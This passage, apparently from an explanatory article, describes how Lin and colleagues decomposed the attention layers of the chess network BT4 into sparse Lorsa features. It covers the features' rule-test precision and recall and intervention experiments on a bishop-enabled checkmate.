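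They extract these units by training a replacement for each attention layer, called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. The replacement takes the same input as the original layer and learns to produce the same output using thousands of very simple parts, only a few of which may be active on each token. Lin and colleagues applied Lorsa to BT4, replacing the 32 heads in each layer with 16,384 Lorsa features, of which at most 30 are active on any square.

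A Lorsa feature computes attention weights $A_{ij}$ in the usual way, including the bias from smolgen. The difference is that each key square supplies a single number rather than a vector. With $\mathbf{w}_V$ as the feature's learned value direction, the feature's activation on query square $i$ is

$$z_i=\sum_{j=1}^{64}A_{ij}\,(\mathbf{w}_V\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)$$

The feature then adds $z_i\mathbf{w}_O$ to that square, where $\mathbf{w}_O$ is a fixed direction. Every square on which it is active therefore receives the same vector, in different amounts. The separate terms of the sum form the z-pattern:

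$$\text{z-pattern}_{ij}=A_{ij}\,(\mathbf{w}_V\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)$$

A z-pattern can be drawn on a board like an attention map, but it multiplies each weight by what the key square supplies. If the two vectors in the earlier example pointed in the same direction, f5 would score 0.3 and c6 would score 1.0, so c6 would correctly be brighter.

This multiplication may explain how a head can follow a fixed pattern and still transmit information about real pieces. Suppose a feature's row for f5 gives 9.3% of the weight to each of the eight squares a knight's move away, whatever stands on them. Suppose also that the feature's value is 1 on a square with the player's own knight and 0 everywhere else. With a knight on d4, the activation on f5 is 0.093. Adding another on e3 raises it to 0.186. If both knights leave, the attention map stays the same but the activation falls to zero. Monroe and Chalmers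 saw piece-movement patterns in CF-240M persist after the piece had left the board. Those heads don't necessarily ignore pieces, since their values may distinguish a knight from an empty square even though their weights don't.

### What the rule tests measure

In Lin and colleagues' rule tests, the layer 5 knight feature mentioned earlier is active only on squares that fit its rule (100% precision), but on just 61% of those squares (recall). Rules for movement features also specify the source, so here the knight's square has to be the main contributor.

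The last column below converts precision and recall into counts, scaled to 1,000 active squares.

| Rule | Layer | Precision | Recall | Fitting squares missed per 1,000 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares next to the player's own king | 1 | 100% | 54.9% | 821 |
| Squares the player's own knight can reach | 5 | 100% | 61.3% | 631 |
| Squares the player's own bishop can reach | 7 | 86.3% | 65.8% | 449 |
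| Squares the player's own bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% | 163 |
| Squares of the same colour as the king's square | 7 | 100% | 8.6% | about 10,600 |

When a feature has high precision but lower recall, its activation is good evidence that the rule holds, but its inactivity is only weak evidence that the rule doesn't. For example, if the knight feature is active on f5, the player almost certainly has a knight that can move there, but the player may have one even when the feature is inactive, because it misses 39% of the squares the player's knights can move to.

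Lin and colleagues think that low recall usually means the rule is too broad. The knight feature might respond only to some knight moves, such as those into enemy territory, while other features cover the rest. The method could also lower recall. They count a feature as active only above 10% of its maximum, and a feature can't be active on a square where 30 others are stronger. Looking at the missed squares would help separate these causes. If those squares have something in common, the rule probably needs another condition.

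Precision has to be compared with chance. Half the board has the same colour as the king's square, so a feature active at random would score 50% on the colour rule. Two knights can reach at most 16 of the 64 squares, so the chance rate for the knight rule is at most 25%, and 100% precision there is much more impressive. It also makes it very unlikely that a fixed offset alone explains the feature's output, since such an offset would often activate the feature without a knight in the right place.

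About 14% of the layer 7 bishop feature's active squares break the rule, compared with 1% for the layer 8 bishop feature, but these percentages don't show where the errors occur. If most of the layer 7 errors are on squares behind a blocking piece, the feature may follow diagonals without fully accounting for blocking pieces. If the errors are scattered, they may be noise from the decomposition.

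### One bishop, three layers

Lin and colleagues also followed a bishop's influence through the network. In their position, White has a queen on h3 and a bishop on d3, and can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The mate depends on the bishop, which controls h7 along the diagonal. BT4 gives the mate a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for another queen capture.

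Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. The layer 7 and 8 features are the bishop features in the table above, while the layer 1 feature has no published rule test. All three write in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between layers 7 and 8, and 0.82 and 0.84 between layer 1 and the other two, compared with 0.17 for random features. The network therefore adds much the same information to h7 three times, and an attention map from any one layer would show only one of these transfers.

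The researchers then set the entries from d3 to h7 to zero in all three features. The features' activations on h7 fell sharply, and the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 23.35%. This is a modest effect, lowering the move's log odds by 0.28, far less than the 1.5 drop Jenner and colleagues used as their threshold for entries in T82. BT4 may receive the same information through other features, or it may rely on the bishop less than a human player would.

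A stronger intervention cut the probability to 0.7%. Lin and colleagues subtracted the features' contributions twice, which reverses them on h7 rather than removing them. The result shows that BT4's choice is very sensitive to this direction on h7, but not that the three features normally account for nearly all of the move's probability.

Another experiment on this position changed what a square received while leaving every attention map in layer 0 the same. A feature in that layer marks squares that an enemy rook protects along a rank. Black's rook on f7 protects the knight on g7, but the knight blocks it from protecting h7, so the feature is active on g7 and not on h7. Copying the feature's activation from g7 to h7 lowered the probability of the mate to 9.32%, and the later layers behaved as if the rook protected the pawn on h7.

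### How closely the features match the network

A Lorsa layer is a trained approximation, so a feature can reflect the replacement rather than BT4. Across layers, the average length of the error is less than 30% of the average length of the output, and the replacements explain more than 60% of the variation in the outputs. The fit is worst for attention in the middle layers, where two of the three bishop features are. The interventions help address this problem because the researchers apply them to BT4's own residual stream, so the changes in move probability come from the real network.

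The features are also not independent evidence for the geometry in BT4's heads. Their training started from BT4's original query, key and smolgen parameters, so a knight-shaped feature may have got its shape from a knight-shaped head. The decomposition adds information about what heads transmit through their values, and a way to separate different functions within the same head.

The rules also depend on human judgement, because Lin and colleagues wrote them by hand, and a different wording could change both precision and recall. Three chess players rated how consistently features matched a pattern, giving Lorsa features 3.73 out of 5 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05. They didn't rate the original attention heads, so we don't know whether Lorsa features are easier to interpret than the heads they replace.

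The largest limitation is probably how the features were selected. The published table has rule tests for nine of about 246,000 Lorsa features, and Lin and colleagues say that some features remain hard to interpret. The nine show that BT4's attention contains some units with clear chess meanings. To estimate how common such units are, someone would have to write and test rules for a random sample of features.
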